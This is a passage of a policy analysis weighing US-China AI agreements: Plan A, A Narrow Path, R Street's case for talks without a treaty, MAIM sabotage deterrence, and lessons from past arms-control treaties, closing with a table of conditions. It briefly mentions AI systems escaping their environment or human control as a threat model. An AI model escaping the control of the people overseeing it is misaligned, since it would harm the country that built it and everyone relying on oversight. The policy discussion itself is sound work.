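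The two countries may also want incompatible terms. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving it American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the forecasters concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but thinks the United States would then have more reason to want one. This only partly answers the objection, because both countries have to want the deal at the same time.

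*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years, starting with national laws that license powerful AI and ban systems that can improve themselves or break out of their environment. A treaty would follow, with an international safety commission and one shared laboratory for the most advanced work. Either the United States or China could begin alone, but its legislature would be restraining its own companies without knowing whether the other country would follow. Supporters can reply that bans on AI escaping control are worth having even if the other country does not follow, but that argument is harder to make for going 20 years without more powerful AI.

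### Doing without a treaty

*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary the free-market R Street Institute wrote the week before the May 2026 summit, welcomes talks but warns Washington not to sign anything. It favors regular contact, voluntary norms and crisis channels. It argues that if the United States accepted limits, other countries could use them to catch up. It also argues that a country that cheated would gain an edge over one that complied, and that cheating would be hard to detect.

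R Street says that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that naval treaties limited, because a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its ability. Supporters of a treaty would instead count chips and computing operations, which is much easier, although better algorithms would weaken those limits too. Talks without a signed agreement would make sense if accidents and misunderstandings were the main dangers. They would not help a government that is willing to slow down but fears that the other will not.

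Another strategy is for Washington to keep the largest possible American lead by limiting China's access to chips and protecting American models from theft. This requires nothing from Beijing at first. But if the lead is only six months, one careful pause could use up all of it.

Supporters of the strategy can answer that tighter controls would widen the gap, and that China would slow down too if the United States did. Kokotajlo's view lends some support to the second point. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. But he wants to use the American lead to start a slowdown, while many supporters of the strategy want to preserve that lead.

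Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher way to restrain a rival. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, others could sabotage the project, with anything from a covert attack on a training run to a strike on the data centre. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

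In the earlier example with invented payoffs, mutual restraint was worth 10, racing alone 12 and mutual racing 4. Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability q and reduces the racer's payoff to 4. Racing alone is then worth 12 − 8q, so a 25 per cent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. The required chance rises with the payoff from racing alone, and would be 62.5 per cent if that payoff were 20. The saboteur has to notice the project in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each of these steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is only 51 per cent, which is enough to deter racing alone when it is worth 12 but not when it is worth 20.

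A government could also attack by mistake. Radar can detect an incoming missile, but a laboratory could switch from serving customers to training a self-improving AI without any change that outsiders would notice. A government that guessed wrong would be launching an unprovoked attack on a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for more openness, which addresses this risk, but letting a rival see inside a data centre would probably require the kind of agreement that deterrence is supposed to make unnecessary.

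### What earlier arms agreements depended on

R Street bases its warning on two treaties. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and R Street argues that the others had by then organised their navies around limits that no longer bound Japan. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly violated it on a huge scale.

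The treaties probably restrained the United States less than R Street suggests. The US Navy had not built all the ships that the 1922 treaty allowed, and Congress did not approve building up to the limits until 1934. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention. But R Street is right about the deception. Moscow blamed contaminated meat when anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 66 people in 1979.

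Compliance with the naval treaty was easier to check than compliance with the biological convention, which explains much of the difference between the two. A battleship takes years to build, and rivals can usually see the work. Japan also had to give two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty. The biological convention has no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. When Washington and Moscow first limited nuclear missiles in 1972, they counted launchers because satellites could see them. By 1991 they trusted the process enough to allow hundreds of inspections within a few years.

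Even limits that countries can verify may only shift competition to what the limits don't cover. After the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships in 1922, the naval powers competed in cruisers. After SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, the Americans and Soviets put more warheads on each missile. Under a cap on AI training, developers would probably work harder on algorithms, or give finished models more computing power to solve each problem.

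Parity also mattered in nuclear arms control. In 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union was far behind and refused, but it accepted limits in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. China later declined for years to join American and Russian nuclear talks, saying that its arsenal was much smaller. This suggests that Beijing would reject any AI deal that kept it behind the United States.

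The naval treaty is a partial exception. Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, partly because the Americans could outbuild Japan. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. They had more reason to after 1931, when a former American codebreaker revealed that the United States had been reading Japan's telegrams during the negotiations.

The fear and shock of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreements. Within a year, they had opened a hotline and agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground, but their first limits on missiles took ten years. A shock may be enough to get two rivals talking, but limits on weapons need other conditions too.

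Domestic support affected how long the agreements lasted. The US Senate never approved the missile treaty that President Carter signed in 1979, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later. In Japan, opponents of the naval limits gained power during the 1930s. Astral Codex Ten cites the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which was suspended in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026.

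### Where the comparison with AI fails

Past arms control treaties limited battleships and missiles that governments owned. An AI treaty would restrict a large industry as well as two armed forces, because companies own most frontier models and sell access to millions of customers. A model is also much easier to copy than a missile, especially if its weights are public.

A forbidden training run might also take months, whereas a country that secretly rebuilt its fleet needed years. Once each superpower could destroy the other, both could tolerate some uncertainty because a few hidden warheads made little difference. A small hidden lead in AI, however, might grow quickly if AI began to speed up its own development. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to become that dangerous, whereas everyone knew from the destruction of Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do.

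Trade deals are a poor guide for a similar reason. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, took a sudden tariff truce as a sign that the two countries could cooperate on AI. If the other side cheats, though, a government can restore a tariff the next day, but it may not be able to recover a lost lead in AI.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that favours cooperation. During the Cold War, each superpower feared the other's missiles much more than its own, but an AI that escapes human control could harm the country that built it. If a government's leaders believe in this danger, they have a reason to restrain their own developers.

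### Forecasts, and how conditions stand

Few forecasts of a US-China agreement have been published, and most are old. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, specifies a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In July 2025, the forecasts were 19 per cent for 2030, 30 per cent for 2035 and 40 per cent for 2040. A second Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks whether the two countries will sign such a treaty before each of those years. In January 2025, 19 forecasters put the chances at 35 per cent for 2030, 59 per cent for 2035 and 71 per cent for 2040.

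Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, but that hardly explains such a large gap, so neither set of numbers deserves much confidence. Both sets predate the 2026 summits. A treaty that monitored AI without limiting it would also count.

In July 2026, Plan A's creators put the chance of their plan "or something like it" at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Lawfare says Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, but gives no new figure.

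The table lists the main conditions for each proposal and their status in early December 2026. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Proposal | Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | Each government has its own reasons to act | Partly met | Officials in both countries recognise the dangers, but China's required tests mostly cover content and Washington has no binding federal rules |
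| | Experts regularly compare methods | Partly met | Officials talked in September, but there is no evidence of the round due in November |
| Red lines and shared tests | Both agree which abilities are too dangerous | Partly met | Leading scientists do, and China's draft export rules name some |
| | A common test, and the power to stop a model that fails | Unmet | The governments have announced no such test, and no American agency has clear authority |
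| MIRI's draft treaty | Leaders fear superintelligence enough to halt | Unmet | Trump opposes binding rules, and Beijing puts the use of AI first |
| | Inspectors can find and monitor nearly all large clusters | Unmet | There is no shared register, and many of the methods are still in research |
| | A shock changes leaders' minds | Partly met | The break-ins and hacking advances of 2026 alarmed officials but produced no limits |
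| Plan A | China would rather slow down together than stay behind | Partly met | It is behind and short of chips, but has not asked for a slowdown |
| | Washington would let China catch up | Unmet | American officials want to sustain their lead |
| | Each can destroy the other's new computing power | Unmet | Neither country has built the sites or switches |
| A Narrow Path | National laws ban the most dangerous AI | Unmet | Neither country licenses frontier training |
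| Talking without signing | Both governments want to talk | Met | They agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue |
| | A working incident channel | Partly met | They agreed to create one, but there is no evidence that it works |
| Keeping the largest lead | The United States is ahead | Met | It leads by about six months and has far more computing power |
| | Controls keep chips scarce in China | Partly met | The shortage is real, but Chinese companies have rented and smuggled chips |
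| | Washington will spend some of the lead on safety | Unmet | No law or accord requires companies to slow down |
| Threatened sabotage | Each can recognise a bid for dominance | Partly met | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| | Each knows what would provoke an attack | Unmet | Neither government has announced a threshold |
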